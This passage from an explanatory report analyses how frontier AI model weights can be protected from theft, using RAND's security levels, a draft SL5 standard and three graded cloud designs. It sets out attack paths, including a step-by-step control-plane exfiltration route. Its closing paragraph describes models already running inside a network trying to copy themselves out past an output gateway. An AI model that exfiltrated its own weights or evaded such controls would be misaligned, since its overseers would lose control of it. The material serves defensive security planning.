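50 GB × 12 months = 600 GB a year, or 60% of the model

This is 12 times the SL4 cap for the same model, and a thief who needed only the discounted 100 gigabytes could take them in two months. The protection comes mainly from the reviewers, who have to notice when a disk contains weights instead of research results. Encoded weights can look like ordinary measurements, so the reviewers would need to understand the data before signing for the disk.

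The second kind of storage is a tamper-proof module for machine learning, modeled on the hardware security modules that hold encryption keys. The module could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would prevent it from outputting the weights. RAND expects all models in production to use such modules. Staff would have to load the weights onto the module inside the isolated network before it could leave.

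RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches. It notes that the companies that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most important keys in similar devices. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because such a key is tiny and is used for one simple calculation, while a frontier model takes up a terabyte and runs across many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND left open how modules should share weights with each other and how to stop users from reconstructing the weights through fine-tuning.

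Experts still treated such a module as future work in 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports how leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the most important areas for progress in AI security. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof weight module eighth. The ranking came from the experts consulted, but its agreement with RAND's report isn't entirely independent, because two of the paper's senior figures, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, also co-wrote that report.

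### The 2026 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* turns part of this into specific requirements. The SL5 Task Force published version 0.1 in March 2026. The standard's threat model is RAND's OC5 attacker, which has about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

The draft's primary case is a developer that is close to automating AI research and gets most of its model's value from work inside the company. That developer would lose less by cutting off public access than a company with a popular chatbot would.

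The design has two layers of isolation. The outer layer is an air-gapped network for training, research and internal use of the model, and no part of it is publicly accessible. It may connect several buildings, including offices in different cities, through encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic.

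This network contains *weight enclaves*, which hold the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave, so researchers can't write and run programs there interactively. Experiments that the model designs run elsewhere on the isolated network.

| Question | RAND | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* |
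|---|---|---|
| Where are the weights? | On an isolated network or in tamper-proof modules | In weight enclaves inside an air-gapped network |
| Can the public use the model? | Yes, through the modules | Not from this network |
| How much data may leave? | 50 GB a month from the isolated network | A hardware limit for each enclave, with no figure yet |
| How do weights reach another site? | Inside a module | On encrypted physical media |

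The single-facility rule could seriously disrupt training that spans several data centers, because the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data. The draft's speculative alternative is for staff to carry updates between sites once a day. A courier carrying one terabyte a day would average about 93 megabits a second, over 7,000 times the rate of the SL4 cable. Training might then continue in some form, but the courier's disk would become one of the most attractive targets for theft.

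The buildings have to follow standards for rooms that hold highly classified US intelligence. They can't have windows unless safety codes require them, they need shielding to keep radio signals in, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Vendors need a constant escort. An ordinary cloud region can't meet these rules because it connects to the internet and the provider's technicians work there on their own. A specially built facility run with an outside company might meet them if the developer controls entry.

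The draft also calls for AI chips that control their own memory without relying on the processor and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in the circuits that do the calculations. No existing chip meets these requirements, and new hardware features take years to develop, so developers need to negotiate with chip makers early.

The schedule for SL5 is tight. In May 2025, Thiergart spoke of giving US developers the option of SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. The draft gives a date of 2028 or 2029, which is the same or slightly later, and cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, the model that most needs SL5 could be built before SL5 is available.

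Version 0.1 covers only measures that take a long time to prepare. It expresses uncertainty about whether private companies can screen staff well enough without government help, and whether any encryption makes long-distance links safe against states. It also leaves undecided whether enclaves need their own rack, room or building. The draft allows a company's own security chief to certify its facilities, but questions how much assurance that provides.

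### Whether the extra measures would stop a state

RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would cost the most in productivity, collaboration and company culture.

SL4's hardware rules respond directly to a weakness in SL3, whose limits on copying and output are largely software settings. An attacker with a year to work and several previously unknown flaws to exploit could change those settings, and on a commercial cloud could perhaps do so through the provider. Those who thought SL3 already sufficient still have a better case than it may seem. SL3 doesn't try to keep out employees planted by an intelligence service, but its limits apply to them too, and a spy who can take only a small fraction of the model each year isn't much of a threat.

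A slow cable limits even an OC5 operation, because no software flaw can make the cable carry more data. Developers can cite this limit to those who thought no defense could hinder such an operation. But the attackers could instead recruit the people who approve disks, steal a courier's load or alter a chip before delivery. The doubts about staff screening in the draft standard support the skeptics on this point. RAND's cautious wording, that someone "could plausibly" claim SL5 protection, is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

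Even if the skeptics are right about OC5, SL4 may still be worth its cost. OC4 operations far outnumber the few that states give top priority, so a developer is much more likely to face an OC4 attacker, unless its model is valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a top priority.

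## One cloud organization graded against the levels

An imaginary developer with 600 employees keeps a one-terabyte model in an AWS organization with seven accounts:

| Account | What it holds | Who administers it |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Guardrails over the other six accounts | Cloud operations |
| Logs | Access records that nobody can edit | Security |
| Keys | The master key for the weights | Security |
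| Weight storage | The encrypted weight files | Storage team |
| Training | The servers that produce new weights | Training team |
| Research | Experiments and the AI agents that help with them | Research engineering |
| Inference | The servers that run the model for users | Serving team |

The developer could build this organization in three ways:

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
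| Location | Standard region | Government region, with its own organization and sign-in | Locked room for the developer's machines only |
| Other users of the machines | Possibly other customers | None | None, and the developer's own staff do the repairs |
| Research on the weights | 60 researchers can read the file | Reviewed functions, or any code under an output cap set in software | The same, with a cap set by hardware |
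| Changes to access rules | One administrator | Two people, after a security review | Two people, after a security review and a 24-hour wait |
| Master key | Key service in the keys account | The same service, with a dedicated hardware module | Inside the protected hardware |
| Weights in memory | Plaintext | Plaintext | Confidential computing |

In version C, the cloud accounts still organize everything outside the room. All three versions also meet the rest of the SL2 list, such as hardware security keys and regular searches for stray copies. Without those measures, even version C would reach SL1 at most.

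### Six attacks on the three versions

Five of the attacks roughly match vectors that RAND's experts scored from 1 to 5. The last column applies RAND's rule that a defense belongs in the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1.

| Attack | Closest vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defense due at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen engineer credential | Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
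| Malicious administrator | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Hypervisor flaw | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Provider technician | Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Compromised control plane | Code flaws in the access control system | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |

The sixth attack, a sustained state operation, is an OC4 attack by definition. It can combine the other five attacks and use a large stock of zero-days, for which OC4 scores 4 and OC3 scores 2.

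Two of these scores may overstate the risk. The zero-day score covers any useful flaw, and a flaw in a major provider's hypervisor is probably much harder to find than most, so it is reasonable for RAND to require dedicated machines only from SL3. The control plane score assumes an average technology company, and a large cloud provider should be better defended. But a score of 2 means a 20–40 percent chance of success, so a developer that claims SL3 can't dismiss this attack as a problem only for SL4.

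| Attack | Does version A stop it? | Does version B stop it? | Does version C stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen engineer credential | Only if the engineer has no right to read the weights | Yes, because no engineer can read the file and the cap limits output | Yes, and no login can raise the cap |
| Malicious administrator | A storage administrator, but not an organization administrator | Yes, if nobody can get around the second approval | Yes, including a pair who try to enter the room |
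| Hypervisor flaw | Not on machines that other customers use | Yes, other customers can't run code there | Yes, for the same reason |
| Provider technician | Only through the provider's own controls | Only through the provider's own controls | Yes, if guards keep the provider's staff out |
| Compromised control plane | No | Only if the breach doesn't reach the government region | Yes, it has no connection into the room |
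| Sustained state operation | No | No | Partly |

Version A's weakness against stolen credentials comes from its 60 researchers. At SL2, RAND asks for a new touch of the hardware key at every sensitive interaction, or when a short time (for example, 60 seconds) has passed since the last one. A thief who takes over a researcher's session therefore has little time to request the file, but a download that starts before the next touch is required can finish.

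The attack on the control plane shows most clearly what version B lacks. Suppose the attacker controls the systems that serve the government region:

1. The attacker issues credentials for the inference role.
2. The storage service checks the role's permissions and the bucket policy, finds both in order, and delivers the encrypted file.
3. The key service checks the key policy and decrypts the data key for the same role.
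4. The attacker adds a network route that avoids the gateway with the output cap, and copies the file out.

This single failure defeats every control that version B adds to version A. The two-person rule doesn't help because it covers only changes that pass through the developer's own deployment system. The dedicated machines don't help because the attacker doesn't need to share a machine with the developer.

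### Counting independent layers

RAND requires two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The second layer at SL3 protects against attackers who occasionally have a zero-day or a new method, and SL5 requires more layers because its attackers can produce both at a high pace.

An audit of version A might list the account policy, the role permissions and the key policy as three layers. Different teams may even write them. But all three depend on the same two systems:

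| Control | Fails with the provider's control plane? | Fails with the company's sign-in system? |
|---|---|---|
| Account policy | Yes | Yes |
| Role permissions | Yes | Yes |
| Key policy | Yes | Yes |
| Output gateway in the cloud | Yes | Yes |
| Key manager in the developer's own building that checks attestation | No | Only if its administrators use the same sign-in |
| Slow cable | No | No |

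A short calculation shows how much this matters. If an attacker has probability *p* of defeating each layer, and the layers fail independently, the chance of defeating all *n* layers is *p*ⁿ. Now suppose that a shared system fails with probability *c* and that all the layers fail with it. The chance becomes:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ

With illustrative values of 20 percent for *p* and 5 percent for *c*, the results are:

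| Layers | Chance of theft if they are independent | Chance of theft if they share a control plane |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 5.0% |

Adding more layers on the same control plane cannot bring the risk below 5 percent. A developer in that position gains more from one control that does not depend on the provider than from five more policies.

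Shared administrators have the same effect as a shared control plane. If one team manages both the bucket policy and the key policy, a single bribed employee may be able to change both. If each layer has its own administrators and every change needs two of them, four layers need at least eight administrators and eight layers need at least 16. Most of these people count towards RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy the weights. At SL5, 16 administrators would leave only four places for everyone else.

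RAND doesn't explain how to count layers. If each layer must protect the weights without the others, a slow cable isn't a layer, because it doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the room. A more useful method is to count the layers on each path to the weights and grade the system by the path with the fewest.

| Path to the weights | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
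| Over the network | 1: the control plane | 1: the control plane | 3 or 4: the boundary device, the cable and confidential computing, plus sign-in if the model isn't public |
| Physical access to a running server | 1: the provider's controls | 1: the provider's controls | 2: guarded entry, and confidential computing with locked-down software |
| Lowest count | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second physical layer in version C is weak because of TEE.fail, but an intruder who gets past the guards would still need control of the server's operating system, which runs only approved programs. This is a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but a much smaller one for a state with a stock of zero-days.

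The count also depends on testing. RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately and to count any layer's failure as a failure of the system's security, even if another layer would have stopped the theft. Cloud customers usually can't attack the provider's control plane, but they can simulate its compromise by giving the testers administrator rights over all seven accounts. In versions A and B, the testers would have the weights within an hour. In version C, they would control everything outside the room but would still have to get past the boundary device.

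### Staff and testing behind each grade

RAND's benchmarks also cover the people around the system, and a cloud provider can't supply most of these measures:

| Level | Security team | Outside and internal testing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Qualified people on call at all hours, who may be contractors | Accredited outside firm; rewards for people who report flaws | Regular training and mock phishing attacks |
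| SL3 | 24 people or 5% of headcount, whichever is larger; at least one with hands-on experience of state-level hacking groups | Continuous testing, including of buildings; elite outside team with the design, the code and employee logins | Background checks; screening every six months for sensitive roles |
| SL4 | About 100 people, at least ten with such experience; some who can find major zero-days | Outside team with a record against foreign intelligence services; constant attempts to smuggle data out of the protected setup | Monitoring of everyone with access to the weights; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors |
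| SL5 | The SL4 team, plus specialists who search full time for new flaws | The SL4 tests | Physical protection for senior officials and people with sensitive access |

A company of 600 needs a security team of 30 under the SL3 rule and about 100, or one employee in six, under the SL4 rule. At SL3, companies with fewer than 480 employees need the minimum of 24, which is 12 percent of a company of 200. A small developer can rent the machines for version B in an afternoon, but hiring the security team may take a year or more.

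Some SL4 tests run automatically. For example, RAND suggests having a program inside the protected setup constantly try to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet, so that the developer can find holes in the isolation before an attacker does.

Staff vetting at SL4 goes well beyond what most companies do. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND models vetting on the US program that checks the reliability of staff who work with nuclear weapons. RAND also hopes for support from counterintelligence agencies, which a private company can't arrange alone. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a private substitute with five tiers of clearance. Only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and the checks for the top two tiers include interviews with the employee and their references.

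At SL4, RAND also wants the security team to be able to veto network, product and workplace decisions that could weaken security, even commercially important ones. If the chief executive can overrule the team to meet a launch date, version C's hardware may not stay as the team designed it.

### Provisional grades

| Version | Grade | Main assumption behind the grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
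| A | SL2 | OC2 attackers can't break the provider's control plane or hypervisor | The changes in version B and a second independent layer |
| B | SL2 | The same assumption | A second independent layer, which would support SL3 |
| C | SL3 | Guards and locked-down software together stop a gang or a lone insider with physical access | Chips that resist physical attack, and two more layers on the physical path |

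Each grade is also valid only if the organization has the staff and tests required for that level. Version C with a security team of ten would fall short of the SL3 benchmark, however good its hardware.

The missing layer justifies version B's grade, because the design has no other defense if the provider fails. The grade may still seem harsh, since version B meets many SL3 requirements and is much safer than version A against dishonest employees. A developer could argue that RAND's flexibility about means should cover the missing layer, but that argument is weak because the layer requirement exists for cases in which another defense fails unexpectedly.

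The most likely remedy is to use confidential computing on the dedicated machines and move the key to a manager in the developer's own building. With attestation, forged credentials would no longer be enough to get the key. The developer would have to confirm that the provider offers confidential computing for GPU servers in the government region. It would also have to ensure that the approved software can't be made to output the weights, since an attacker who controls the cloud could still send requests to that software.

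Version C has most of the visible features of SL4 but falls short of that level. RAND's "when available" wording arguably allows for the weakness of current chips, but not for the missing layers. An OC4 operation has a year to plant someone on the repair staff, and version C has only two layers between that person and a running server. A developer could much more easily defend the claim that version C would stop most OC4 attacks over the network, but SL4 covers every path of attack.

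None of the versions comes close to SL5. Version C would need six more layers on its weakest path, and because it connects to users, it can't have the isolated network that RAND requires for weights outside tamper-proof modules.

### AI-assisted attackers

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND marked seven of its 38 vectors as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific attacks. It didn't mark searching for zero-days or for flaws in access control systems, but AI models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

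The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections to measure how far a model can carry an attack without human help. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the attack in two of ten attempts.

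These results bear on the line between OC1 and OC2, which RAND draws partly by skill and money. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a full attempt costs $1,000, RAND's upper limit for an entire OC1 operation. An OC2 budget of $10,000 would pay for ten attempts. If each succeeded independently with a probability of 30 percent, the chance of at least one success would be:

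1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

On a network like AISI's, then, an amateur with a capable model could do work that used to require a professional. But AISI gave the models initial access to the network, which had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off alarms. On a monitored network, failed attempts might well alert the security team before one succeeded. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

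Alarms could therefore matter more against automated attackers. One of RAND's SL3 measures is the honeypot, a decoy such as a fake weight file on a server that no employee uses. An automated attacker that tries everything it finds would probably open the file and trigger an alert. RAND notes that many experts consider honeypots ineffective, but they formed that view before models could carry out attacks of this length.

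In newer tests, the security company Irregular gives models a goal to achieve against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, without planting a flaw for them to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model succeeded in 63 percent of the easy challenges and 30 percent of the medium ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 14 and 15 percent. These results show that models can succeed against weaknesses that testers haven't prepared. They can't be converted into RAND's scores, because achieving a goal against one product isn't the same as advancing through a company's defenses towards its weights.

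OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. "Critical" is the highest category on OpenAI's risk scale, and the company placed Astra in it the following month.

None of these tests measured a whole attacker class, which also includes people, infrastructure, time and access. An AI model doesn't give attackers a wiretap or a job in the provider's data center. A rough test of the grades is to assume that AI raises each class by one step for technical attacks only. An OC2 attacker then gets OC3's 2024 score for finding zero-days but keeps its own score for bribery.

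| Vector | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual zero-days | 2 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Zero-days at scale | 1 → 2 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 5 |
| Widening access the attacker already has | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Code flaws in the access control system | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The unchanged rows are also an assumption. In 2026, a panel consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even amateurs. But the panel was assessing the theft of research ideas, which an employee can give away in a conversation, so the rating doesn't directly apply to stealing a terabyte of weights.

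This test hurts version A most. The OC2 score for flaws in access control rises above 1, so by RAND's rule SL2 would need a defense against them, and version A has none of its own. Its grade would then depend on whether the provider finds flaws in its control plane before attackers do. Providers can use the same models to search their own code, and unlike most attackers, they can see all of it. The SL2 grade is therefore still defensible, but less certain than in 2024.

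The developer can also reduce the risk from flaws that already have a fix. At SL2, RAND allows up to 21 days to install security updates on production systems. Attackers can study an update to learn what it repairs, and a model that does 20 hours of expert work unaided could greatly speed up that analysis. The developer of version A should adopt the SL3 deadlines, which are seven days for critical updates on production systems and two days on personal devices.

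The test strengthens the case for a second layer in version B. An OC3 attacker's chance of exploiting a flaw in an average company's access control system rises from 20–40 percent to 40–60 percent. Version B would still lose the weights if such an attack succeeded against the provider.

Version C changes least because better software attacks help little against its cable and boundary device, and its physical path still depends mainly on people. The software inside the room is more exposed because a model may find flaws that human reviewers missed.

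The attacker may also be a model already running inside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. An agent that found a way around the gateway in version B could send out the whole terabyte in minutes, while the cable in version C would limit it to 50 gigabytes a year.
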